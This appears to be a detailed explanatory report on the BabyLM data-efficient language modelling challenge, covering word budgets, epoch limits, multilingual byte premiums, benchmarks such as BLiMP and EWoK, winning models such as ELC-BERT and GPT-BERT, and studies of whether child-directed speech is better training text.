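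One defence of using machine-written text is that parents have also heard and read much more than their children, and nobody adds the parents' experience to the child's total. The objection is that machine-written text differs from what people say. Jumelet and colleagues left it out of the Multilingual track's corpora because studies had found that it uses rare language less often, has more uniform sentence structures and contains less human-like conversation.

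### Reading the same words again

An epoch is one full pass over the training corpus. The data budget limits the number of words in the corpus, while cumulative exposure is the number of words a model reads during training, counting every repeat. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words has a cumulative exposure of 1 billion. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on a Strict-Small entry, treats the two as separate limits:

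| Track | Largest corpus | Greatest cumulative exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Strict-Small | 10 million words | 100 million words |
| Strict | 100 million words | 1 billion words |

At first the organisers set no limit on how many times a model could go through the corpus. Warstadt and colleagues gave three reasons in 2023: models usually need several passes over a corpus this small to reach their best performance, people can keep learning from language they remember hearing, and the organisers wanted to leave entrants free to experiment. A year later the organisers kept the rule, adding that in their own tests more than a couple of passes brought only minor gains.

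Some researchers went much further, training LTG-BERT for 1,500 passes over the 2023 corpus, according to Trhlik and colleagues. That is about 147 billion words, which an average Denver child would need some 32,000 years to hear. Training LTG-BERT took roughly as much computing as training the original BERT.

In the 2024 contest, entries that used more computing tended to score higher, and in 2025 Charpentier and colleagues capped the number of passes a model could make through its training text. They accepted that a child might keep learning from the memory of something after first hearing it, but judged tens or hundreds of repetitions of every sentence implausible. They also wanted to keep the contest fair, since a well-funded group can afford many more passes than a small one. They did not cap computing itself, partly because it is harder to measure and partly because, by some estimates,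 a child's brain has more computing power available than these models use.

The limit is set in words because entrants can define an epoch differently. In 2025, for example, the organisers' image-text models made four passes over the captions for every pass over the plain text. Each epoch therefore contained 250 million words, and four epochs reached the one-billion-word limit. BabyLM's website summarises the rule as a maximum of ten epochs, but the word limit allows a model to make 20 passes over a 50-million-word corpus.

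Entrants count words by the spaces between them. Counting subword tokens would give a much higher total. GPT-BERT, one of the organisers' own models for 2025, processed about 1.6 billion tokens in ten passes over the 100-million-word Strict corpus, which works out to roughly 0.62 words per token.

Whether memory justifies ten passes depends on how closely remembering a sentence resembles hearing it again. On a second pass, a model gets every sentence again word for word, while people soon forget the exact wording of most sentences, even if they remember the meaning. Replaying everything an average child hears by age 12 another nine times at the speed of speech would take about 56,000 hours, more than half the hours in those twelve years. Recall might be faster than speech, but it would have to cover every passing remark as well as the memorable ones.

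Estimates of how many words children hear already count repetitions, such as those of a favourite story or song. If a parent reads a 500-word book aloud 50 times, a recorder worn by the child picks up about 25,000 words. The 56 million words that an average child hears by age 12 therefore include repetitions, and the comparable figure for a model that uses its full allowance is 1 billion, about 18 times as many. It would be right to compare the child's total with the 100 million words in the corpus only if remembering a sentence is worth about as much as hearing it again.

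Since 2025, entrants have had to save copies of a model during training, after every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that. A researcher who thinks repetition is unrealistic can test the copy saved at 100 million words, when a model using the full corpus has normally completed one pass through it. That copy may do worse than a model designed for a single pass, because its developers planned for ten passes.

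### Matching budgets across languages

Counting the spaces between words doesn't work for Chinese, which has none, and is unreliable for comparing Dutch with English, because Dutch runs many compounds together. For the Multilingual track, the organisers adjust for these differences with the byte premium, a measure developed by Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*. A byte is a small unit of computer storage, and the measure compares how many bytes two languages need for the same content:

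- byte premium = bytes in the language ÷ bytes in an English version of the same text
- English-equivalent size = size in bytes ÷ byte premium

In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a character from another script takes two or more. Chinese characters take more bytes than English letters, but a Chinese text needs far fewer characters, so it takes about the same number of bytes as its English equivalent.

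Arnett and colleagues calculated the premiums from translated text. For each pair of languages, they took up to 100,000 matching passages and averaged the ratio of their sizes. They then gave each of 188 languages a single value, chosen so that the values together best fitted all 2,656 pairs. The premium is 5.10 for Burmese and 4.34 for Georgian, so a gigabyte of Georgian has about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

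BabyLM uses premiums of 1.0516 for Dutch and 0.9894 for Chinese. At about 5 bytes a word, including the space, 100 million English words take up 500 megabytes. An equal split of the budget among the three languages would give about 167 megabytes of English, 175 of Dutch and 165 of Chinese, which together are still equivalent to 100 million words.

The adjustment is therefore small for these three languages, but it could matter a lot for Burmese. Part of a high premium reflects how computers store a script. When Arnett and colleagues compressed their texts with a standard program, a premium of 4.0 fell to about 1.7. In their tests, adjusted sizes predicted how well ten multilingual models performed in different languages slightly better than raw sizes did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13).

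Two corpora with the same English-equivalent size, calculated using the byte premium, would contain about the same amount of text if translated into English. That doesn't show that a Dutch child and a Chinese child hear that much by the same age, because the byte premium doesn't measure children's exposure to speech as a recorder does.

The track's corpora come from BabyBabelLM, in which Jumelet and colleagues collected text for 45 languages. Nine languages have the equivalent of 100 million English words, 15 have 10 million and 21 have 1 million. The top nine are Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Indonesian, Persian and Ukrainian, which together make up about 84 percent of all the text. Chinese also has its own contest, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that 18 teams submitted models to the final stage.

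For most languages, a researcher who knew the language looked for transcribed speech to children, conversations children might overhear, schoolbooks, children's books and suitable subtitles. When these ran out, the team filled the remaining space mainly with film subtitles (excluding categories such as crime and horror) and sometimes with Wikipedia or web pages. For 16 languages, the team had only general multilingual collections.

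The corpora vary widely even among the languages with the most text. The Bulgarian corpus has 28 million tokens of children's literature but only 94,000 tokens of speech to children, recorded with five toddlers. The French-specific sources total about 13 million tokens, including 4 million from CHILDES and 6 million from subtitles, mostly from a cartoon for toddlers. The Dutch corpus contains nearly 7 million tokens of secondary-school exams for students aged 15 to 18, who are older than BabyLM's cutoff of 12.

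Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge that their corpora are only a "gross approximation" of what a native speaker hears and reads. They also warn that differences in content limit comparisons between languages. If a Bulgarian model learns grammar more easily than a French one, the reason could be the grammar itself, or that one model was trained on more novels and the other on more cartoons.

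## What models learn from 10 to 100 million words

The BabyLM organisers measure what models learn from their word budget by giving every entry the same tests, which grew in number from four in 2023 to nine in 2026. Most concern English grammar and meaning, but newer ones also cover knowledge of the physical world and how closely models resemble human readers and learners.

### How the tests work

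The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 minimal pairs, each made up of two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable. A pair might contrast "The keys are on the table" with "The keys is on the table". A model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

The human score on BLiMP, about 89 percent, measures how often an individual judge picks the intended sentence. It comes from 20 paid judges who each saw 335 pairs. Bazin and colleagues suggest that the judges' combined answers, which were right 96 percent of the time, may be a better standard. A model that scores 86 percent is 3 points below the individual score and 10 below the combined score.

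A supplement to BLiMP covers questions and dialogue. For example, if one speaker asks a question beginning "Can I", the other's answer should begin with "You", not "I".

GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE test language understanding. In one task the model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage, and in another it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. When the organisers gave their own small models these tasks in a prompt, the models often did no better than chance. Entrants therefore fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on examples of each task, so the GLUE score partly reflects this extra training.

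Other tests are about knowledge and reasoning:

- **EWoK** checks whether a change of context changes which statement is more plausible. If a box is heavy, "Ana struggled to lift it" should be more probable than "Ana lifted it easily", and the reverse if the box is light.
- **COMPS** introduces an invented word for a kind of animal or object and checks whether the model gives it the properties of its category.
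- **Entity Tracking** describes objects being moved between boxes, then offers five descriptions of what a box contains.
- **Global PIQA** asks about everyday physical actions. The organisers announced it shortly before the 2026 deadline so that entrants couldn't tune their models to it.

The remaining measures compare models with people. One uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word, which is high for improbable words. People tend to spend longer on such words. The reading score measures how much better surprisal predicts reading times than word length, frequency and similar factors do alone. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* gives the formula and an example:

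- gain = (variance explained with surprisal − variance explained without it) ÷ variance left unexplained without it
- (24% − 20%) ÷ 80% = 5%

A reading score of 5 can therefore be a meaningful result. The word-learning score is the correlation between when a model learns words and the ages at which children learn them. To estimate when the model learned each word, the software fits a curve to the word's falling surprisal across copies of the model that entrants save during training. A positive score means the model learns words in roughly the same order as children, and a negative score means the order tends to be reversed.

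(The full list of 2026 tests is in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).)

### The first winner and the Llama 2 claim

The 2023 contest received 31 papers and 162 models. ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both the Strict and Strict-Small tracks. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, which processes text in a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, each layer receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. ELC-BERT instead learns how much weight to give each earlier layer's output.

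The table compares its results with the best of the organisers' simple baselines and two models trained on far more text. All scores are from Warstadt and colleagues, converted to percentages except for MSGS.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, Strict-Small | 10 million words | 80 | 67 | 74 | 0.29 |
| Baseline, Strict-Small | 10 million words | 63 | 53 | 62 | 0.10 |
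| ELC-BERT, Strict | 100 million words | 85 | 77 | 78 | 0.47 |
| Baseline, Strict | 100 million words | 75 | 68 | 70 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa | 30 billion words | 87 | 76 | 79 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 75 | 84 | 0.26 |

MSGS tests whether a model prefers grammatical rules to superficial ones. Researchers fine-tune the model on sentences such as "The big dog barked", labelled 1, and "A dog barked", labelled 0. These labels fit both a grammatical rule (the sentence has an adjective) and a superficial one (the sentence contains the word "the"). Test sentences such as "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked" fit only one of the rules, so the model's answers show which one it follows. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one.

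Press coverage has repeated the claim that a BabyLM winner beat Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The winner did score higher overall and on BLiMP, its supplement and MSGS, with a lead of one point on BLiMP. Llama 2 scored 6 points higher on GLUE, even though the organisers only showed it examples in a prompt, while entrants fine-tuned their models on the tasks.

ELC-BERT beat Llama 2 overall, 0.74 to 0.71, because of MSGS, which had 20 percent of the weight. Its 0.21 lead on that test was worth 0.042 overall, more than its 0.03 margin, so Llama 2 would have been slightly ahead without MSGS.

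(The paper's text also says that the winning architecture beat RoBERTa on everything except GLUE. According to its own table, RoBERTa had the higher BLiMP score.)

ELC-BERT's new way of combining layers may not have mattered much. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) cites a follow-up by Wilcox and colleagues that reached similar scores without it. Both ELC-BERT and the runner-up in the Strict track were based on LTG-BERT, a version of BERT that combines several earlier improvements to the transformer. ELC-BERT was also trained for more than 450 passes over the Strict corpus and more than 2,000 over the smaller one.

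### How GPT-BERT works

Charpentier and Samuel won both text tracks again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, from a field of 31 papers and 64 models. GPT-BERT is a single network trained on both GPT's task of predicting the next word and BERT's task of filling gaps. With "the dog chased the cat" as an example, training works like this:

1. The developers start from LTG-BERT, keep ELC-BERT's weighting of layers, and add gates that control how much each part of the attention mechanism contributes.
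2. They make two copies of the training text.
3. With the first copy, the model learns to predict the next token. At "dog" it has access only to "the dog", and it has to predict "chased".
4. In the second copy, they hide some of the tokens, as in "the dog ____ the cat". The model can now use the words on both sides of the gap.
5. BERT would make its prediction at the position of the gap. GPT-BERT makes it one position earlier, at "dog", so in both tasks each position produces a prediction for the token that follows.
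6. Each training batch contains a mixture of the two tasks. The developers found that one part next-token prediction to seven parts gap-filling worked well on a variety of tests.

The finished model can continue a text, as GPT does, or fill a gap, as BERT does. Combining the two tasks likely helps partly because each makes up for a weakness in the other. With next-token prediction, the model learns at every position but sees only the preceding words. Gap-filling lets it see the words on both sides, but it learns only from the hidden tokens, which are between 15 and 30 percent of the text in the organisers' later versions.

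Another 2024 entry, AntLM, supports this explanation. It alternated between the same two tasks, with 6 passes of next-token prediction, then 60 of gap-filling, then 6 more of next-token prediction. It scored lower than GPT-BERT but beat the baselines.

| Model | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, Strict | 86.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 58.4 |
| Runner-up, Strict (BabbleGPT) | 77.9 | 69.5 | 71.7 | 52.0 |
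| Best baseline, Strict (LTG-BERT) | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.4 | 51.9 |
| GPT-BERT, Strict-Small | 81.2 | 69.4 | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| Runner-up, Strict-Small (DeBaby) | 74.2 | 63.7 | 73.7 | 54.3 |
| Best baseline, Strict-Small (BabyLlama) | 69.8 | 59.5 | 63.3 | 50.7 |

GPT-BERT scored 17 points above the Strict baseline on BLiMP, but the baseline was weak. The organisers had trouble training the baseline model, LTG-BERT, stably, and it scored far below the 85 that ELC-BERT had reached with a similar network a year earlier. GPT-BERT scored only about 1 point higher than ELC-BERT.

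The winners had also changed the training text. According to Bazin and colleagues, a third of it came from the BabyLM corpus, a third from FineWeb-Edu (a collection of educational web pages), and a third from Cosmopedia (a collection of machine-written text). The contest result therefore doesn't show how much of their success came from the method and how much from the text.

Hu and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for track and type of network, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of training compute was associated with 2.7 more points on the average test score (p < 0.01). Ten times as much compute would correspond to 2.7 more points if the logarithm is base ten, or 6.2 if it is natural. This is a correlation across entries, so it may partly reflect other advantages of well-equipped teams, such as more time to tune their settings.

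In the same data, entries with a new training task scored 4.5 points higher than others, those with a new corpus 4.8 points higher, and those with a new architecture 3.5 points higher. Entries that tried to build in knowledge of linguistics scored 7.3 points lower.

### Winners that lost to the baseline

The third round, in 2025, was the first to limit how many times models could repeat their training data. It had 32 models from 15 teams, counting those in workshop papers. There were separate prizes for language tasks and for similarity to people. The tests of similarity covered reading times, word learning and the forms people give to invented words. For example, a model's probabilities for "ved", "veeded" and "vode" as the past tense of "veed" should match people's preferences.

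The organisers trained several versions of GPT-BERT as baselines. The table includes the one with the best average in each text track.

| Track | Model | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | CLASS-IT, human-likeness winner | 20.4 | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Strict | Simple Diffusion, language winner | 12.6 | 58.4 | 35.5 |
| Strict | GPT-BERT baseline | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |
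| Strict-Small | MoEP, human-likeness winner | 31.5 | 53.2 | 42.3 |
| Strict-Small | AMLM, language winner | 8.4 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| Strict-Small | GPT-BERT baseline | 18.7 | 56.1 | 37.4 |
| Interaction | BLM, winner on both | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Interaction | Organisers' baseline | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |

In the Strict track, this GPT-BERT baseline beat both 2025 prizewinners on both measures, so the winners were the best new entries but not the best models trained on 100 million words. In the Strict-Small track, the winners beat the baselines on the measures for which they won prizes, although AMLM led the best GPT-BERT version by only 1 point on language tasks.

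The winning methods were quite different from each other:

- **CLASS-IT** takes a small trained model and fine-tunes it on examples of instructions and responses.
- **Simple Diffusion** learns to restore text in which different amounts are hidden, including most of a passage.
- **AMLM** hides the tokens that the model finds hardest to predict more often than easy ones, and updates this choice as the model improves.
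- **MoEP** divides parts of the network into specialised modules, called experts, and combines their work.

MoEP's human-likeness score came largely from the word-learning test. AMLM had the lowest human-likeness score in the table and one of the better language scores, so a model can be good at language tasks without resembling people. Charpentier and colleagues found that the two kinds of score tended to rise together in every track except Strict-Small.

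Once repetition of the training text was limited, models that used more computing no longer scored clearly better in either text track. This is some evidence that earlier winners had benefited from repeating their text hundreds of times, although there were far fewer models to compare than in 2024.

### The 2026 leaderboard

Choshen and colleagues kept GPT-BERT as the main baseline for the fourth round. The round's workshop was part of the EMNLP conference in Budapest in October 2026. The public leaderboard, which is separate from the workshop's awards, ranks entries by the plain average of all nine tests. By 8 September, the highest Strict-Small score was 42.25, for a model from Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University that planned and ran the experiments itself. The best entry from another team scored 41.80.

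Qiushi Engine first trained a model partly on shortened restatements of the source text, which left room in the word budget for more material. It then continued training with more of the nearby clues hidden, so that the model had to use information from earlier in a passage. If someone in a passage moves a key from a drawer to a box, for example, the model shouldn't conclude that the key is in the drawer just because keys are often kept there. This second stage raised the score only from 42.02 to 42.25.

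The individual tests are more informative than the average. The table compares ten leading models with two official baselines, whose scores come from *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026).

| Test | Random guessing | GPT-2 baseline | GPT-BERT baseline | Ten leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 50 | 65.2 | 71.7 | 67.1–73.1 |
| BLiMP supplement | 50 | 57.3 | 63.2 | – |
| EWoK | 50 | 50.6 | 49.5 | – |
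| COMPS | 50 | 51.8 | – | – |
| Entity Tracking | 20 | 19.1 | – | 16.6–29.4 |
| Global PIQA | 37.5 | 35.1 | – | 36.1–40.7 |
| GLUE, after fine-tuning | – | 63.8 | 65.1 | – |

The GPT-2 baseline is clearly above chance only on the two grammar tests, leaving aside GLUE. Its overall score is 37.38, so the leader is 4.9 points ahead. About a third of that lead comes from the two human-likeness tests, on which the baseline averages −3.3 and the leader 4.1. (GPT-BERT's listed overall score, 28.46, is misleading because the leaderboard counts its missing results as zero.)

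None of the ten leaders comes near the 81.2 that GPT-BERT scored on BLiMP in 2024 with the same number of words. The limit on repetition is probably one reason, but GPT-BERT was also trained on a different mixture of text, and the organisers have since rewritten the evaluation software.

Small differences between entries may not mean much. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK, Entity Tracking and the BLiMP supplement as secondary measures because they appear noisier. A 1-point change in the overall average could come from a 9-point change on one of these tests.

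More text helps a little with world knowledge. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports an EWoK score of 59.5 for one entry in the larger track, the highest there when the paper was written. GPT-BERT scored 58.4 in 2024. The GPT-2 baseline for the larger track had a word-learning score of −11.6, a weak but statistically significant tendency to learn words in the opposite order from children.

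### Reordered text, images and teachers

The most popular idea in 2023 was curriculum learning, in which a model starts with easy text and moves on to harder text, somewhat as children do. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried it. They sorted sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or surprisal, or gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most found no consistent improvement, including a team that systematically compared many kinds of curriculum.

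Curriculum learning was still the most common approach in the next two rounds, but it was not among the best. In 2024, entries that used it scored 3.6 points lower than others after adjustment for their other methods, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Using the model's errors to guide training has worked better. AMLM, for example, uses them to change which words the model has to predict, and keeps the text in the same order.

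Training on images as well as text has been equally disappointing. Three teams entered the first image-text track in 2024, and the organisers awarded no prize because none beat their baselines. In one test, models were given a picture of dirt on top of a light bulb and had to choose between the captions "a lightbulb on top of dirt" and "dirt on top of a lightbulb". The best entry averaged 52.6 on the image tests and 61.3 on the text tests, compared with 54.5 and 65.2 for the best baseline. The only entry in 2025 did much worse than the baselines.

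Two papers at the First BabyLM Workshop in 2025 reported image-text models that beat BabyLM baselines, so the failure is narrower than these results suggest. One used gates to control how much visual information the model used for each token. The other averaged the parameters of an image-text model with those of a text-only model, because image-text models tend to do worse on language-only tests. The organisers also acknowledged that the ready-made image features they supplied may have held entrants back.

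In the Interaction track, the winning student model, BLM, wrote story endings. A Llama model scored each ending for readability, coherence and creativity, and the student learned to write endings that scored higher. On average, BLM scored only 0.3 points more than the organisers' baseline, in which a teacher model corrected the student's writing.

The published scores only partly support the organisers' view that no Interaction entry outperformed the Strict models. BLM averaged 37.6, higher than both Strict prizewinners but lower than the GPT-BERT baselines and a Strict model from a workshop paper (39.0). Using a teacher therefore didn't make the student worse, but ordinary training on text remained more effective.

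### What the models learn well and what they miss

At this scale, models learn common grammatical patterns best, and they learn many of them from the first 10 million words. GPT-BERT's BLiMP score rose only from 81.2 to 86.1 when its training text grew from 10 million to 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues compared several studies and found that models given more text performed about the same on the rules they had already learned and often didn't improve on the ones they hadn't.

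Gap-filling models from the 2024 contest also learn a wide range of constructions, including some that look identical but have different meanings. Other skills appear later. The 2025 entries began to improve on the past tense of invented words only after the first 10 to 50 million words of training.

Models do much worse on the rules at the centre of the debate over innate grammar, such as the one for yes/no questions. A learner who moved the first auxiliary in "The man who can swim will leave" would ask "Can the man who swim will leave?" In the studies that Bazin and colleagues compared, models trained on child-scale text tended towards this wrong rule, and GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on such questions. Increasing the training text from 10 to 50 million words did not help, although an average child shows knowledge of the rule after hearing about 21 million.

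Models also do poorly on questions in which one phrase is the object of two verbs, as "which paper" is the object of both "file" and "reading" in "Which paper did you file without reading?" After training on about 10 million words of transcribed conversation with children, models were hardly better than chance at recognising such sentences.

Models trained on BabyLM text have some trouble even with simpler questions, such as "What did the dog chase?" Here "what" stands for the missing object of "chase", a relationship linguists call a filler-gap dependency. Researchers tested four of these models: two basic GPT-2 models and two successful contest entries, including BabbleGPT. They measured whether a question word made a later gap more probable, and whether the models distinguished acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. The models learned part of the pattern, but they often failed to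 extend it from one construction to another or to recognise all the places where a gap isn't allowed.

Most of these failures involve models that predict the next word, which generally score lower on grammar tests than gap-filling models. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words scores 75 percent on BLiMP, 11 points below GPT-BERT. A stronger model might therefore learn more of these rules from the same amount of text.

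Outside grammar, even the best models know little about the world and struggle to track changes described in a passage. They are also much worse than children at recognising when a reply breaks the ordinary expectations of conversation, according to a 2025 workshop paper that Charpentier and colleagues chose for an award.

Models of this size can't reliably pick up a new task from examples in a prompt either, so they still need fine-tuning for GLUE. Charpentier and colleagues cite research on larger models that developed the internal mechanism for this skill only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than the 1.6 billion that GPT-BERT processes in ten passes.

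## Whether child-directed text teaches models better

GPT-BERT and the other contest winners learned from mixtures of conversation, stories, subtitles and web pages, so their scores don't show whether speech to children is especially good training text. To find out, researchers have to train the same model on equal amounts of each kind of text, because a small child-directed corpus and a huge web corpus differ in both size and content.

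### BabyBERTa

The best-known case for child-directed speech predates the BabyLM contest. In *BabyBERTa* (2021), Huebner, Sulem and colleagues trained a small version of RoBERTa on about 5 million words of American English speech to young children, taken from CHILDES. Because BLiMP contains many words that rarely occur in speech to children, they wrote a new set of minimal pairs, Zorro. BabyBERTa chose the right sentence in Zorro 80.5 percent of the time, compared with 81.0 percent for the original RoBERTa, which was trained on 30 billion words.

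BabyBERTa could learn from 6,000 times fewer words than RoBERTa more because of a change in training than because of its child-directed text. RoBERTa learns by predicting hidden words, but about one in ten of the words it has to predict stays visible, so the model only needs to copy it. Huebner and colleagues removed these cases, and the score rose from 56.4 to 80.5 with the same 5 million words of training text.

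Even that gain depended on how they scored the test. They first showed the model every word of a sentence. A model that has learned to copy visible words does badly when tested this way, whatever it has learned about grammar. They then repeated the test, hiding one word at a time.

| Model | Training text | All words visible | One word hidden at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 5 million words, child-directed | 77.9 | 78.0 |
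| BabyBERTa, with copying | The same | 60.5 | 77.6 |
| RoBERTa | The same | 59.9 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa | 10 million words, Wikipedia and books | 64.4 | 78.1 |
| RoBERTa | 30 billion words | 82.5 | 90.2 |

(BabyBERTa's scores here are averages over ten runs, while the 80.5 came from the best of three.)

When the models are tested by hiding one word at a time, the large RoBERTa scores 12 points higher than BabyBERTa, and a RoBERTa trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia and books matches BabyBERTa. The near-tie between BabyBERTa and the large RoBERTa in the main result is therefore weak evidence that child-directed speech is unusually good training text.

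A better test is to train BabyBERTa on different corpora. It scored 77.2 with CHILDES, 73.0 with Wikipedia and 79.0 with Newsela, a collection of news articles rewritten for schoolchildren. Huebner and colleagues chose test words that were about equally common in all three, so familiar vocabulary can't explain the differences. The Wikipedia model did worst on pairs involving questions, which make up at least 40 percent of sentences in CHILDES and no more than 1 percent in Wikipedia.

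Huebner and colleagues describe the corpora as roughly equal in size, but their Wikipedia corpus had about 500,000 sentences averaging 24.7 words, or about 12 million words. If those figures are right, the child-directed text did better with fewer than half as many words.

Combining all three kinds of text gave the best score, 83.8, compared with 78.9 for a similar amount of Wikipedia alone. Rewritten news did slightly better than speech to children, so the benefit seems to come from simple and varied language rather than from conversation with children.

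### The wrong rule for questions

A model can score well on Zorro on average and still fail on a particular rule. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models trained on the speech in CHILDES learn how English forms yes/no questions. Excluding the children's own speech left 9.6 million words, and the models trained on 8.5 million of them. The models were transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Both did well on most of Zorro.

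The main experiment used statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and six possible questions made from each, including the correct one, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Both kinds of network most often preferred "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts the first auxiliary at the front instead of the main one. The correct question ranked fifth of the six.

More than 70 percent of the networks' choices relied at least partly on word order. Two of the six options relied only on sentence structure, so random choice would have picked one of them 33 percent of the time. The LSTMs picked one of these 26 percent of the time and the transformers 27 percent.

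Another experiment trained the networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs based on real conversations. They nearly always began an ordinary question with the right word, because the first auxiliary is usually also the main one. When the two differed, the networks began with the first auxiliary more often than with the main one, which would have been correct. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they tended to choose the same word wherever it stood in the sentence. Children aged three to five also make mistakes with these questions, but rarely this kind.

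Whether the networks had as much text as a child depends on whether we count all adult speech or only speech addressed to the child. At the Denver average of 4.6 million words a year, 8.5 million words is about 22 months of adult speech. But if only 30 percent of that speech is addressed to the child, the corpus equals about six years of directed speech, more than most children have heard when they learn the rule.

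Yedetore and colleagues trained on only one kind of text, so their result doesn't show that another kind would have worked better. Earlier work by Mueller and Linzen suggests that simpler language can help. Their models learned to form questions correctly from much less text when the language was simple than when it came from sources like Wikipedia, according to *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025).

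### Five corpora of 29 million words

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, compared all the English in CHILDES with four other corpora of the same size: Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, a sample of the BabyLM mixture, and a synthetic corpus they called TinyDialogues.

TinyDialogues contains about 130,000 short conversations that GPT-4 generated, each involving a child aged 2, 5, 10 or 15. Each prompt specified the child's age, the other people present and the type of conversation, such as an explanation or an argument. It also required a particular noun, verb and adjective that children of that age would know. In one example, a toddler asks a babysitter why the paddling pool is empty.

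Feng and colleagues trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa on each corpus. They tested grammar with the Zorro benchmark, and word meaning by correlating the models' word-similarity scores with human judgments.

| Training text | Word types | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, word similarity | RoBERTa, grammar | RoBERTa, word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 74,500 | 78.3 | 0.24 | 58.4 | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 96,000 | 78.5 | 0.42 | 78.5 | 0.27 |
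| Subtitles | 301,000 | 81.0 | 0.38 | 62.6 | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 443,000 | 82.9 | 0.42 | 59.4 | 0.30 |
| Wikipedia | 644,000 | 78.2 | 0.32 | 60.8 | 0.34 |

GPT-2 models trained on CHILDES did about as well on grammar as those trained on Wikipedia or TinyDialogues, but they were clearly weak on word meaning. Training on the BabyLM mixture gave the best grammar results, as training on a mixture had with BabyBERTa. A large vocabulary alone didn't help much, since Wikipedia had by far the most word types and the lowest grammar score.

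The RoBERTa results are harder to interpret because most of the grammar scores are close to the 59 percent that Huebner and colleagues got from RoBERTa before adapting it to small corpora. These scores may reflect the model's design more than its training text. TinyDialogues is a clear exception, but each figure is an average of only two runs.

It is also unclear why TinyDialogues did better than real conversation, because the two differ in several ways that could matter. TinyDialogues utterances average 13.4 words, compared with 3.9 in CHILDES, and have no false starts or transcription errors. Its conversations are spread evenly over the four ages, while about 90 percent of CHILDES involves children aged two to five.

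Feng and colleagues also used language models to test whether children benefit from hearing simple speech first. GPT-2 scored 75.6 on the Zorro grammar test when the CHILDES conversations ran from the youngest child to the oldest, 77.6 in reverse and 76.9 in random order. The scores differ by at most 2 points, and repeated runs with the same order typically varied by just over 1 point, so there is little sign that the order mattered. Shuffling the utterances within each conversation lowered the score by 1.0 points for GPT-2 and 2.4 for RoBERTa, even though Zorro tests single sentences.

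Huebner and colleagues had found a larger effect of order. BabyBERTa scored 80.3 when it trained on CHILDES before the rewritten news, and 74.3 in the reverse order. But training in a fixed order generally gave worse results than drawing sentences at random, so starting with speech to children was better than ending with it, but not necessarily better than mixing it with the news.

Feng and colleagues concluded that children need less language than models because they learn more efficiently, not because they get better data. The experiments support only the narrower claim that neither the words in children's conversations nor the order in which children hear them is enough to make these models efficient.

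### Wikipedia in three languages

Padovani and colleagues extended the comparison with Wikipedia to French and German. They used 4.3 million words of each kind of text in English, 3.8 million in German and 2.3 million in French. One of their tests, CLAMS, covers only subject–verb agreement, as in "the author next to the guard laughs".

A test can favour one corpus simply because its words are more common there. "Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the English CHILDES corpus and five times in the Wikipedia one, while "president" occurs 49 times in CHILDES and 1,473 times in Wikipedia. Padovani and colleagues therefore built a fairer version, FIT-CLAMS:

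1. They listed the nouns and verbs that appear in both corpora, in both singular and plural.
2. They sorted these words into ten groups, from rare to common, separately for each corpus.
3. They took one noun and one verb from each group, which gave one word list based on CHILDES and one based on Wikipedia.
4. They made pairs that differ only in the subject, such as "the farmer next to the guards arrives" and "the farmers next to the guards arrives", and checked whether the model gave "arrives" a higher probability in the correct sentence.

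The table gives the results for their GPT-2-style models. The FIT-CLAMS scores are for the CHILDES word list, which should suit the models trained on CHILDES.

| Test | Language | Trained on CHILDES | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | English | 61 | 61 |
| Zorro | English | 76 | 69 |
| CLAMS | English | 60 | 71 |
| CLAMS | French | 64 | 80 |
| CLAMS | German | 69 | 81 |
| FIT-CLAMS | English | 63 | 72 |
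| FIT-CLAMS | French | 78 | 86 |
| FIT-CLAMS | German | 73 | 83 |

CHILDES was ahead only on Zorro, partly because of the pairs involving questions. Wikipedia led on agreement in all three languages, by 8 to 10 points on the CHILDES word list and by 12 to 21 on the Wikipedia one. In the RoBERTa-style models, the advantage on Zorro disappeared. (The paper's text describes a modest advantage for CHILDES there, but its table has Wikipedia ahead, 67 to 66.)

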